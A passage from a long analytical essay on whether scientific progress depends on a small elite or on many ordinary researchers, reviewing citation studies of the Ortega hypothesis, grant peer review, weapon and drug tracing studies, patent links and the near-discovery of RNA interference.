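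Fame mattered more when people had less other evidence of quality. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for novel papers and for younger or less eminent investigators. Even the comparison group had won competitive prizes, so the study measured only what already well-known researchers gain from becoming more famous. Recognition may matter more for unknown researchers.

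Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011) seem to have found a much stronger effect in *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes*. They studied 124 Nobel laureates and found that citations to the laureates' earlier papers rose sharply after a landmark paper, sometimes even when the earlier papers were on other topics. But they had no matched papers to show what would have happened without the landmark paper. A landmark paper can also make an author's related earlier work more useful, which a Howard Hughes appointment cannot do.

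Winning the Nobel Prize does not seem to bring a lasting rise in citations. According to Nintil, a 2020 study by Li and colleagues found that laureates' average citations per paper fell by about 11 percent after the prize and later recovered. The Coles had earlier found that physicists who would win between 1961 and 1965 averaged 62 citations in 1961, while those who had won in the preceding five years averaged 42.

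These studies concern credit for finished work. Merton also argued that recognition brings money, equipment and good students, which improve later work. Azoulay and colleagues designed their study to exclude this effect, but it could still explain part of the difference in Q. If it does, a newcomer's prospects would depend on the resources they received as well as their ability.

### How well selectors can pick

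Differences between researchers, whatever their cause, lower a newcomer's expected contribution only if selectors can detect them. Li and Agha (2015), as reported by Nintil, examined this using grants from the US National Institutes of Health, where panels of scientists score each application. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, including past funding and institution, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7.3 percent fewer publications and 14.8 percent fewer citations. This suggests that reviewers saw something in the applications that a CV would not have shown.

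But if the relationship holds across the whole range of scores, a grant scored two standard deviations worse would get only 27 percent fewer citations on average, which is small compared with the differences between individual papers. Other studies have found that scores predict poorly which funded grants will do well. These findings are partly compatible, because a score can be related to average results while predicting little about any single grant.

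The restricted range of the applicants explains more of the conflict. Funders fund only applicants with high scores, so studies of funded grants compare people whom reviewers rated nearly equal. Traag points out that each round of selection weakens the correlation between scores and quality among those who remain, even as it raises their average quality. Similarly, height can help people make a basketball team even if the tallest players on the team aren't its best.

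To calculate the size of this effect, suppose that a funder accepts the top fifth of applicants, that reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, that applicants' later citations follow the lognormal curve with a sigma squared of 1.3, and that funding does not affect citations. If r is the correlation between scores and the logarithm of citations among all applicants, the funded fifth will receive a share of all applicants' citations equal to Φ(r × sigma − 0.84). This is the earlier formula for the share of the top papers, with sigma multiplied by r because reviewers predict citations imperfectly.

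| Correlation, all applicants | Correlation, funded applicants only | Mean citations if funded (all applicants = 1) | Mean citations if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 2.19 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.09 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the funded group averages 75 percent more citations than a random selection would, even though scores account for only 4 percent of the variation among funded applicants. Someone who studied only those applicants might wrongly conclude that review was nearly worthless. But review has limits, since rejected applicants would still have averaged 81 percent as many citations as the whole pool.

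Restricted range cannot explain every disagreement, because Li and Agha also studied funded grants. It also doesn't prove that reviewers can separate strong from weak applicants across the whole pool. Testing that requires results for rejected applicants, and such comparisons can be biased in either direction. Traag describes a study of the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*, in which reviewers' decisions on papers predicted later citations. But publication in a prestigious journal itself increases citations, so the decisions may have partly caused the citations they appeared to predict. Comparing funded researchers with the best of the unfunded ones can instead make reviewers look worse than they are, because citations are so noisy that the best of a large rejected group may come out ahead through luck.

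The variances found by Sinatra and colleagues suggest that a physicist's Q has a correlation of only 0.43 with the logarithm of a single paper's citations, but about 0.9 with the average of that logarithm over twenty papers. Selectors who judged people alone could do no better than this, even if they knew every Q exactly. Reviewers who can also judge a project's promise might do better on single papers.

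Most newcomers have too short a record for anyone to know their Q with much confidence. If a selector ranked physicists by the citations of one existing paper and took the top fifth, the rejected four-fifths could still expect about 93 percent as many citations per future paper as the whole group. Selection would probably work better in a broader pool, because this estimate comes only from physicists who had lasted at least 20 years. It leaves out people who left early, whose first papers tended to have somewhat fewer citations, so differences in Q among everyone who tries to enter a field may be larger and easier to detect.

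## Whether major papers rest on the work of ordinary scientists

A funder that could reliably identify the researchers whose papers will be cited most could do without everyone else only if those papers depend little on other researchers' work. If a major paper uses measurements, methods and small results from hundreds of obscure researchers, a field that loses those researchers will lose the paper too, but the loss might be small if the paper draws mostly on other major papers. Since about 1970, sociologists and information scientists have tried to find out which is the case by examining the reference lists of important papers.

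### Three hypotheses

The *Ortega hypothesis* holds that scientific advance depends substantially on the work of many average scientists. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants*, compare this to an iceberg, with leading research as the tip. The rival *Newton hypothesis*, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that advance comes mostly from a small elite building on earlier elite work. In 1976 Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin added the *Ecclesiastes hypothesis*, named after the biblical book's passage on time and chance. It treats scientific advances as the product of luck, much as evolution works on random variation.

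The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset would probably have rejected the hypothesis that bears his name. In *The Revolt of the Masses*, he argued that Newton and his contemporaries had unified physics, and that later scientists could extend it only by confining themselves to ever narrower fields. He thought this specialisation turned the typical scientist into "a modern barbarian". He wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre", but he meant this as a complaint about modern civilisation.

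*Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) compares this passage in the book with the version Jonathan and Stephen Cole quoted when they made the hypothesis famous. The Coles had left out several sentences without marking the gap. In those sentences, Ortega describes much of physics and biology as "mechanical work of the mind which can be done by anyone, or almost anyone". Hoerman and Nowicke conclude that he considered all modern scientists mediocre and never divided them into an elite and a supporting mass.

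Endre Száva-Kováts, who published a critique of the "false" Ortega hypothesis in 2004, read Ortega somewhat differently. In his reading, Ortega thought that science is mostly the work of geniuses who build on one another, as Einstein built on Kant and Mach, and that commonplace people work within the framework the geniuses provide. The two readings differ on whether Ortega recognised an elite within science, but neither has him claiming that great discoveries rest on a pyramid of small ones. The missing sentences are close to the Coles' own later argument that ordinary scientists do necessary work that plenty of other people could do.

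### The Coles' study of physicists

For *The Ortega Hypothesis (1972)*, the Coles took the most-cited paper by each of 84 university physicists and looked up who wrote the work it cited. The table gives the results as Nintil reports them. The last column, calculated from the other two, compares how often the papers cited an average member of each group with how often they cited an average physicist outside it.

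| Group of cited authors | Share of references | Share of physicists | References per head, relative to other physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the nine leading departments | 60% | 21% | 5.6 times |
| Holders of at least one honorific award | 70% | 26% | 6.6 times |
| Authors with more than 60 citations in a set period | 43% | 8% | 8.7 times |

Nintil describes the 8 percent as a share of papers, but the comparison only makes sense if it is a share of physicists.

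The Coles then examined the ten most-cited papers in the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. The authors these papers cited were again cited much more than the average author. Less-cited papers showed the same pattern. The Coles concluded that even minor research depends mainly on work by a small elite, and that relatively few physicists produce work that later discoveries build on.

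They also pointed out that most papers were rarely cited. Of the articles the *Physical Review* published in 1963, 80 percent had four or fewer citations in the 1966 *Science Citation Index*, and 47 percent had one or none. But each edition of the index covered only one year of citations, so an article cited once in 1966 might collect ten or more citations over its lifetime.

Other researchers soon repeated the exercise. According to Kretschmer and Müller (1990), in *A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis*, Green got the same result in criminology and Oromaner in American sociology. Snizek found that Dutch physicists behaved broadly like American ones, but the pattern was not strong enough to reject the Ortega hypothesis completely. More experienced Dutch physicists tended to cite less-cited authors. If eminence grows with experience, the Newton hypothesis implies the opposite.

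Within weeks of the Coles' paper appearing, Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, told readers of the *Spectator* that the Coles had demolished the idea that humble research prepares the way for genius. Dixon added that many research papers have no readers except their authors, and asked why governments should not reduce the number of unproductive scientists. However, a citation index does not record who read a paper, and the Coles had called their own conclusion about the size of science tentative.

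### The argument that lesser scientists are replaceable

The Coles themselves reported that scientists outside the elite produced 15 to 20 percent of the work that important papers cited. If that work mattered, the field seems to have needed the people who did it. The Coles gave two answers to this objection.

One was that most ordinary scientists are not even in the 15 to 20 percent. Nintil illustrates this with an example of three leading researchers and 100 others. Each leader publishes a paper that cites ten of the others, with no overlap, so 70 of the 100 go uncited. In principle, the field could lose those 70 people and still produce the same three papers.

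This works only if the same 70 people go unused every time. If each year's important papers instead drew on the work of a new random 30, dismissing 70 people at random would remove 21 of the 30 needed the next year. Within ten years, 97 of the original 100 would have been useful at least once. Real fields are somewhere in between. In the study of physics hiring described earlier, nearly half of one group of new assistant professors received no citations over eleven years, far more than a new draw each year would produce. But the departments presumably hadn't known in advance which ones these would be.

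The other answer, about the 30 whose work did get used, is the "functional equivalents" argument mentioned earlier. The Coles thought it would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, but easy to replace a scientist cited once in one of his papers. They put laboratory technicians in the same position as the cited scientist.

The Coles accepted that these people's tasks are necessary. That concedes a lot, because the Ortega hypothesis is about whether science depends on ordinary work. If a field has 30 necessary tasks and 100 people who can do them, 70 people are spare, but if it has 100 tasks, nobody is. The Coles therefore needed evidence that physics had more ordinary physicists than ordinary tasks. Reference lists can't provide this, because they don't show the useful measurements that nobody had time to make.

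The Coles suggested, on the basis of this replaceability, that physics could train about half as many new PhDs and spend more on each remaining scientist. They saw that a smaller profession might put off some very able people, but thought departments could recognise promising applicants and that better conditions might make science more attractive. Stephen Cole withdrew the suggestion in 1985.

### The test on 868,000 papers

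Bornmann and colleagues returned to the question with a much larger collection, the roughly 868,000 articles and proceedings papers that 6,578 journals published in 2003. About 367,000 were in the physical sciences, 249,000 in the life sciences, 211,000 in the health sciences and 41,000 in the social sciences. Scopus, a citation database, linked these papers to about 9.8 million references to papers published since 1996.

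Bornmann and colleagues counted the citations that each paper, citing or cited, received in the five years after publication. They then sorted the papers into six classes by citation rank, with cutoffs at the top 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent. This let them compare, for example, how often papers in the top 1 percent and papers in the bottom half cited earlier papers in the top 1 percent.

They derived a prediction from each hypothesis. If the Ortega hypothesis is right, highly cited and less cited papers should refer equally often to work of middling impact. If the Newton hypothesis is right, highly cited papers should refer to highly cited work more often than other papers do. If the Ecclesiastes hypothesis is right, the number of citations a paper receives should have no systematic relation to the number received by the papers it cites.

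The results matched the Newton prediction in all four fields. Papers in the top 1 percent cited earlier top papers more than papers in any other class did, and medium-impact papers cited medium-impact work more than top papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences.

The pattern may be weaker because social scientists divide into schools that share few goals and methods, so they may not agree on which earlier work is central. Another possible reason is that much of their literature was missing from the data. Scopus covered only 3 percent of the references in social science papers, compared with 31 percent in the physical and health sciences and 43 percent in the life sciences. Data with so few of their references are very weak evidence of what social scientists rely on.

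To check whether researchers simply cite whatever is already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 1.2 million references to papers from 2002. Most researchers who published in 2003 had finished writing before anyone could know how often the 2002 papers would be cited. The pattern hardly changed. They concluded that funders might do best to concentrate scarce money on people who have already published highly cited work, especially in the life and health sciences.

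### What the reference lists can show

Any group that researchers select for being highly cited will fill a large part of reference lists, because citations are what qualified its members. On the lognormal curve described earlier, with a sigma squared of 1.3, the top 1 percent of papers receive 12 percent of all citations. If every author in a field, brilliant or not, chose references in the same way, 12 percent of each group's references would go to those papers.

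The same point greatly weakens the Coles' most striking comparison. On the same curve, the top 8 percent of papers receive 40 percent of citations, so it is not surprising that 43 percent of references went to the top 8 percent of physicists. Citations to people are probably even more concentrated than citations to papers. In 1961, a scientist needed 58 citations to be in the top 1.08 percent of the index, more than ten times the average, whereas the curve puts that threshold at about seven times the average.

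The other two rows of the Coles' table avoid this circularity, since neither a post in a leading department nor an award is defined by citations. But physicists in leading departments probably collect more than their share of citations from all papers, including unimportant ones. Evidence that important papers depend especially on elite work would have to show that they give it a larger share of their citations than unimportant papers do.

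The Coles interpret this comparison in the opposite way from Bornmann and colleagues. The Coles thought their case was stronger because little-cited papers also relied on the elite. In Bornmann and colleagues' test, identical reference patterns in major and minor papers would count in favour of the Ortega hypothesis. The difference they found is also compatible with that hypothesis. Suppose that minor papers give 80 percent of their references to ordinary work and major papers give 50 percent, but that no major paper would have been possible without that 50 percent. The data would then match the Newton prediction even though every major paper rested on ordinary work.

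The difference may also come partly from specialities with different citation habits. Bornmann and colleagues seem to have ranked papers within each broad field, and their life sciences include both biochemistry and agriculture. Suppose a field has two specialities of equal size, one busy and one quiet, that never cite each other. The field's top 1 percent of papers are all in the busy speciality, where every paper gives 30 percent of its references to top papers. Papers in the quiet speciality give none. If three in ten papers in the field's bottom half come from the busy speciality, the bottom half gives an average of 9 percent of its references to top papers, compared with 30 percent for the top papers themselves. Yet within each speciality, major and minor papers give the same share of their references to top papers. Ranking papers within narrow specialities would show how much of the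 real difference arises this way.

A famous paper could also increase citations to the papers it cites, because many people see its reference list and some copy from it, as the repeated misprints described earlier suggest. This problem is worst in the check that used only references to 2002 papers. Citations to those papers were counted from 2003 to 2007, just as any famous 2003 paper that cited them was becoming widely read. For a 1998 paper, counting ended in 2003, before this could happen, but by then authors already knew that the paper was popular, which is the other source of bias. The similar results from both sets of references are reassuring, but they don't rule out some effect from each bias.

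Self-citation may also contribute to the pattern, because a large research programme whose papers all do well will often cite its own earlier successes. Bornmann and colleagues could not remove self-citations because too many authors share a name (the database had 8,173 documents from 2009 by authors called Singh). They cite an earlier study in which self-citations did not explain the overall link between a paper's citation count and those of the papers it cites, but they think self-citations could explain part of the strong pattern in the life and health sciences.

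Even taken at face value, the figures show that many references go to work outside the elite. Across all social science papers, fewer than 10 percent of references went to the top 1 percent of papers, and in the physical sciences fewer than 20 percent did. The life sciences offer the strongest support for the Newton hypothesis. Nintil reads the graph for that field as showing that more than half of the references in top papers went to other top papers, and less than 10 percent went to the lower 90 percent of papers.

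But a major paper also depends indirectly on the work that its references cite. If half of the references at each step are to papers in the top 1 percent, only one in eight chains of three references stays within that group. Most of the research on which a major paper indirectly depends could therefore be outside the top 1 percent, although an indirect source may matter less than a direct one.

Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2004) found in *Standing on Academic Shoulders* that influence within a field runs mainly from top universities to lower-ranked ones, but that a significant amount also runs the other way.

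### Influences that never reach the reference list

The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who had edited the *Physical Review* for many years, was one of three critics whose letters *Science* printed in 1974. He argued that physics experiments depend on techniques and devices that many people have improved over time, but that the resulting papers seldom cite this work. He also argued that citations favour theory, because a theoretical paper can be relevant to a whole field, while fewer people are interested in the measurements that support it. On this account, much of the ordinary scientists' work that major papers depend on is of the kinds least likely to appear in reference lists.

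The Coles' argument about technicians also serves as a reply to Goudsmit. Someone had to improve the vacuum pump, but many people could have done so. This may well be true of each improvement, but the argument has the weakness described above. The Coles accept that physics needs the work, and they don't show that far fewer people could do it.

MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, argued that all these tests used faulty data and that their results were an artefact. They recommended that governments suspend any policy based on them. Kretschmer and Müller quote the MacRobertses' estimate that a paper's references cover only about 15 percent of the influences on it.

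If that figure is right, the answer depends almost entirely on whose work makes up the missing 85 percent. Suppose influences were missing at the same rate from the physics papers the Coles studied, and the missing ones were spread evenly over all physicists. Members of the nine leading departments would then account for 21 percent of the missing influences and 60 percent of the recorded ones, or about 27 percent overall, which is only a little more than their share of the profession. If the missing influences were instead distributed like the recorded ones, the total would stay at 60 percent.

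Nintil doubts that modern papers leave out nearly so much. The earlier guess that missing influences are even more concentrated than recorded ones draws on cases such as PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA. So many people use PCR without crediting its inventors that full credit would widen the inventors' lead. The hidden citations that Meng and colleagues counted support this guess for famous discoveries. But they found those citations by searching for catchphrases, which cannot identify less famous contributors such as the person who improved the pump.

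The literature on the Ortega hypothesis is a small example of both problems. Hoerman and Nowicke found 26 articles that use the term, and 12 of them cite none of the works in which the Coles introduced it. In a slightly larger set, seven articles repeat the quotation from Ortega, and six of those reproduce the Coles' copying errors. One author changed the book's title to *The Revolution of the Masses*, and two others then repeated the mistake in two papers. The uncredited influence here was that of two prominent sociologists, as Nintil would predict, but one small literature is weak evidence about science in general.

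Nintil argues that MacRoberts and MacRoberts would overturn the Coles' conclusion only if the missing influences were important, more widely spread than the recorded ones, and the work of people who are hard to replace. The last condition matters for judging whether a field could lose one obscure contributor, but it is too strict for judging whether the field could lose half of them.

### Luck and rank

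Turner and Chubin accepted that citations are concentrated but questioned whether highly cited scientists are much better than their colleagues. Scientists might differ only slightly in talent, and luck might decide who becomes prominent. Prominent scientists would then attract attention and cite one another, so their reference lists would look just as the Newton hypothesis predicts. The elite would still produce most of the work that other scientists use, but if some of its members left, other scientists could replace them.

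Bornmann and colleagues treat any link between the citations of citing and cited papers as evidence against the Ecclesiastes hypothesis. But luck that builds on itself would also produce such a link, so their result rules out only luck that affects each paper independently. Nintil makes a similar criticism and argues that the better reply is to measure directly how much fame adds to citations. The study of Howard Hughes appointments in the previous section found only a modest gain, which suggests that reputation alone does not create most of the gap, at least among scientists who are already well known. The physicists in that section had personal factors that stayed fairly constant over their careers. This fits poorly with luck that affects each paper independently, although lasting advantages from an early lucky break could produce the same pattern.

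Kretschmer and Müller suggest that the reason may be social. Psychologists have found that people in ranked groups have most contact with others of similar rank. Kretschmer and Müller tested whether this holds in science, using an author's number of publications as a rough measure of eminence. Authors with similar numbers of publications cited each other more than chance would predict in three journals, covering philosophy, psychiatry and physics, but not in a fourth, on social psychology. Co-authors also tended to have similar numbers of publications. If contact explains whom people cite, elite authors may cite one another partly because they meet at the same conferences, and scientists of lower rank may cite one another for the same reason.

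### Scientists cut off by the First World War

All of these studies compare who cites whom, and Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons cannot show whether the leading papers would have been possible with only top-level work to draw on. A causal test needs an event that cuts some scientists off from earlier work while others keep access to it.

The First World War interrupted scientific exchange between the two sides, and a boycott of scientists from the defeated Central Powers prolonged the separation after 1918. In 2018 the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad with those who had relied on frontier research from their own country. After 1914, citations to recent foreign work fell, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike.

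The scientists who had relied on foreign work then became less productive than the others. They published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Output fell the most in absolute terms among the most prolific scientists.

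This is much better evidence than a reference list provides that the very best papers help others produce important work, because the war cut off access for reasons unrelated to any scientist's ability. It also makes it hard to argue that scientists cite famous papers mainly for show, since losing access to a paper they cite only for show should not make them less productive.

The study is weaker evidence about the value of ordinary work. Researchers cut off from German chemistry lost its routine papers along with the celebrated ones, and the comparison between the top 1 and top 3 percent involves only very successful research. Even if the Ortega hypothesis is true, great papers could matter a lot to the people who use them. If a celebrated paper condenses the results of a hundred ordinary ones, losing it will hurt the researchers who rely on it under either hypothesis. A direct test of the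 Ortega hypothesis would require ordinary work to stop while the best papers kept circulating. The effects might take years to appear, because the best papers already in print would still contain what their authors had learned from ordinary ones.

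## Tracing medicines and patents back to the research behind them

Tests of the Ortega hypothesis based on reference lists use citations to decide which papers are important. Tracing studies don't need to, because they start from a success outside the literature, such as a drug, a patent or a weapon, and trace its origins through files, interviews or references. A drug counts as a success because it helps patients, however few citations the papers behind it have.

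Several of these studies were meant to settle a different question, whether governments should pay for basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind. Basic research isn't necessarily ordinary research, since quantum theory was basic research and some of the best physicists who ever lived created it. But the studies also recorded how many contributions each success drew on, and sometimes who made them.

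### Weapons and civilian inventions

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) reports an early attempt by the US Department of Defense to trace military equipment back to the work behind it. Teams of specialists took 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft, and listed the technology in each that its predecessor had lacked. They traced this technology back to "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months per system, ignored anything before 1945, and documented 710 events.

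Most of the systems drew on roughly 100 to 150 contributions, more than the teams had time to document. About 300 organisations took part, and over 80 percent of the events were used in more than one weapon. The advances also made a larger difference together than they would have separately, so there was no simple way to divide the credit, as with the instrument-builder and the discoverer in the field of ten researchers.

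These findings are better evidence for the Ortega hypothesis than a reference list could be, because engineers had examined what each weapon actually used. The teams also found that many important scientific contributions came from people whom their contemporaries did not consider leading experts. In the cases they examined, the successful researcher had disagreed with colleagues about the best approach, moved elsewhere and found new funding. That counts against funding only established scientists, although someone who breaks with the field and succeeds may not be an average scientist either.

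Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 percent of the events and that only 0.3 percent, about two of the 710, came from undirected basic research. They thought such research mostly reaches engineers in condensed form, through general theories, handbooks and university courses.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, sponsored a rival study, the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced the history of five inventions, some as far back as the 1850s. These were magnetic ferrites (a material used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). About 70 percent of the events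 it identified were "non-mission" research, done for knowledge without regard to application, and all five inventions originated in such research.

The usual explanation for the opposite verdicts is that the studies looked back over different periods. Hindsight's data showed that some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used in a weapon. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that the project had not examined the role of basic science, and that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Wave mechanics dates from the 1920s, which was too early for Hindsight to count it.

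But the difference in periods explains only part of the disagreement. In TRACES, about 70 percent of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the invention. Removing them leaves 21 non-mission events for every 100 original events. Even if the 30 other events all fell within the last 20 years, non-mission research would still make up 41 percent of the remaining events, compared with 0.3 percent in Hindsight. The rest of the gap probably comes from what each study traced and how it classified the research. Hindsight examined improvements to existing weapons, while TRACES examined new inventions and gave its researchers more freedom to decide which work had no application in view. The sponsors of both studies also had an interest in the results.

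Both studies gave every event equal weight. Hindsight counts the transistor as one event and a modest improvement to a single missile as another. A count of events therefore shows that many people contributed, but it can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the minor advances.

### Medicines

For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, such as open-heart surgery. With help from about 140 consultants, they reviewed some 4,000 articles and identified 529 as key to those advances. Of these, 41 percent reported research that had no clinical aim when it was done. Comroe and Dripps classed 62 percent as basic research, which they defined as work on underlying mechanisms, whether or not it had a clinical aim.

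The selection gives some support to both sides of the dispute over how much ordinary scientists contribute. The judges did not go by citation counts, yet they treated only about one article in eight as key, so importance was still concentrated. But they chose 529 articles, or about 53 for each advance, which is far more than a handful of geniuses would be likely to write.

In *Basic Research and Health* (2003), Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the study and concluded that its method was neither repeatable nor reliable. When they used a different method to study advances in newborn care, they classed between 2 and 21 percent of the underlying research as basic.

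More recent tracing has the same purpose. The Harvard Gazette's *Most transformative meds originate in curiosity driven science evidence says* (2018) quotes the dean of Harvard Medical School calling one such paper a compelling argument for investing in curiosity-driven research. Harvard Medicine (2025) gives the example of drugs that lower blood pressure by blocking an enzyme called ACE. Researchers found that a protein in the venom of a Brazilian viper blocks the enzyme, but no company began testing such compounds until the 1970s. Over 40 million Americans now take one of these drugs every day. The link is clear in this case because we can identify both the finding and what the company did with it.

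Williams, Lotia and colleagues (2015), in *From Scientific Discovery to Cures*, replaced such judgements with an automated search. They chose two new drugs, ipilimumab for cancer and ivacaftor for cystic fibrosis. They collected the papers cited in the drugs' clinical trials and applications to the US Food and Drug Administration, and then the papers that those papers cited.

| | Ipilimumab | Ivacaftor |
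|---|---|---|
| Scientists in the network | 7,067 | 2,857 |
| Institutional and departmental affiliations | 5,666 | 2,516 |
| Years of research covered | 104 | 59 |
| Scientists in the core | 15 | 33 |
| Share of the network for which the core serves as a hub | 31% | 49% |

Williams and colleagues identified the core using two measures. One reflects how many papers a scientist has in the network and how many citations those papers have. The other compares the scientist's presence in the network with that in similar networks on related topics, so that scientists who publish heavily on many topics don't automatically rank highest. The team concluded that future cures will depend on broad support for the life sciences, and that narrowly targeted funding alone is unlikely to be enough. In the announcement from the Gladstone Institutes, where the study was done, Williams credited both a broad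 base of knowledge and "special contributions from a few exceptional scientists".

Neither the size of the network nor its small core is strong evidence. The core consists of people with many citations within the network, so its prominence is partly circular, like that of the elite in the Coles' study. The size follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose one paper cites 30 others, each of those cites 30 more, and every paper has four authors. If no papers or authors overlap, two rounds of references produce 930 papers and 3,720 scientists, which is more than in the ivacaftor network. A drug that failed its trials would probably have thousands of scientists behind it too. Williams and colleagues used comparison networks to rank individual scientists but did not compare the two drugs with failed ones.

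They also assumed that authors cite the work that was critical to a drug. In the survey of citing authors described earlier, only 46 percent of references scored 3 or higher for influence on a 5-point scale. If that share applied independently at each step, both references would be influential in about 21 percent of two-reference chains. A fifth of the ipilimumab network is still about 1,500 scientists, so trivial references alone don't explain its breadth. But even an influential paper may not have been necessary, because the drug's developers might have learned the same thing from someone else.

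The network looks narrower if one counts institutions. *Importance of scientific collaboration in contemporary drug discovery and development* found that for sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra, 4 percent of the leading institutions accounted for 90 percent of the collaboration, as weighted in the analysis. This doesn't show that a few scientists did most of the work, since leading universities also employ many ordinary researchers.

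### Patents

Patents allow tracing on a much larger scale. In *The Dual Frontier*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles, and measured the shortest chain connecting each article to a later patent. Among articles with at least one citation, 80 percent had such a chain, and 61 percent of patents led back to an article. The linked articles and patents were typically two to four steps apart.

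The 80 percent figure could arise even if patents cited papers at random, so it is not strong support for the Ortega hypothesis. This is true even though the most cited papers could not make up four-fifths of the literature. Suppose that five later papers cite each paper, and that patents directly cite one paper in 20, chosen at random. Each paper then has five papers that cite it and 25 that cite those, which makes 31 including itself. The chance that at least one of the 31 is cited by a patent is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80 percent. Real citations are much less evenly spread, so this is only an illustration of how easily citation chains can connect most papers to a patent.

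A direct citation is better evidence, though patents cite earlier work partly for legal reasons, to show what was already known. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that papers cited directly by patents also tend to have more impact within science, so the papers closest to inventions are not a typical sample of the literature.

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat looked only at direct links, using about 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 10 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30 percent produced at least one paper that a patent later cited. Basic and applied research grants were about equally likely to produce such a paper.

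The 30 percent is not directly comparable with the 80 percent, since one grant can produce many papers. Still, the contrast suggests that the share of research linked to patents depends a lot on how long a chain of links one accepts. Most grants have no direct link to a patent, but most cited papers have an indirect one. Neither figure measures value, because a patent can protect a product that never sells, and a surgical technique can save lives without a patent.

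### From promising findings to the clinic

These backward traces all begin with something that worked, or at least was worth patenting. A forward study starts with the research and counts how often it leads to something useful. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis (2003) did this in *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications*. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals and found 101 articles with a clear claim that a discovery could lead to a new treatment or means of prevention. They then checked what had become of each discovery by 2002.

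| Outcome by 2002 | Discoveries, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a positive result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Almost every important drug may rest on basic research even if almost no basic research leads to one. If a funder had supported all 101 discoveries and traced back from the one in extensive use, it would find that discovery and miss the other hundred. In *Research Synergy and Drug Development*, Keserci, Livingston and colleagues say that advances such as breakthrough drugs are always collaborative. That may be true, but failed drugs presumably involve just as many collaborators.

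The forward study probably understates what the 101 articles contributed. Twenty years is a short time for basic research, as the dispute between Hindsight and TRACES showed. An article that doesn't lead to the treatment it promised can still supply a method or result that someone uses for another purpose. Some of the failures may also reflect faults in design and reporting, which the next section considers.

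Funding a random half of the discoveries would have halved the chance of getting the one treatment that came into extensive use, so the low success rate doesn't show that most of this research was unnecessary. Better selection might have helped, but editors of leading journals had already found these claims worth publishing, and very few succeeded.

Neither backward nor forward tracing shows what would have happened if someone had not done the work. Tracing supports the Ortega hypothesis insofar as it shows that successful technologies combine contributions from many people, most of them not famous. But it can't establish how many of those people a field could have done without, which would require knowing who else was close to a discovery and why they did not make it.

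### The scientists who nearly discovered RNA interference

RNA interference is a natural process in which double-stranded RNA switches off a gene with a matching sequence. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello identified double-stranded RNA as the trigger in 1998, working with worms, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2006. Chai (2013), in *Moving Beyond Bibliometrics*, interviewed 18 scientists outside the winning team who had worked on related problems, to find out why others had missed the discovery.

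Several groups had seen the effect before. In 1990, plant biologists who added a pigment gene to petunias to darken the flowers got white or partly white ones instead. Another group saw something similar in a fungus in 1992. In 1995, Guo and Kemphues used a strand of RNA to silence a gene in worms and found that the opposite strand, a control they expected to do nothing, worked just as well. Plant virologists reported a related effect in 1997.

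Chai attributes the delay to three barriers. Many worm researchers treated gene silencing as a convenient tool. One of the two scientists behind the 1995 result recalled that "we didn't really care how it worked", as long as they could use it. Plant and animal researchers seldom met or read each other's work, so each group could dismiss its own result as an oddity of one organism. Those who did look for an explanation assumed that double-stranded RNA was inert. Fire and Mello overcame all three barriers, and they knew about the work on plants.

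These are recollections from years later about a single discovery that somebody did eventually make, but they suggest that more researchers help only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose four groups see an anomaly and each has an independent 20 percent chance of explaining it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59 percent, and with eight groups it rises to 83 percent. Now suppose a shared belief has a 50 percent chance of stopping every group, and that otherwise each has an independent 40 percent chance. Each group's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 44 percent with four groups and only 49 percent with eight. A newcomer who doesn't share the belief, or who knows what another field has found, could help a great deal.

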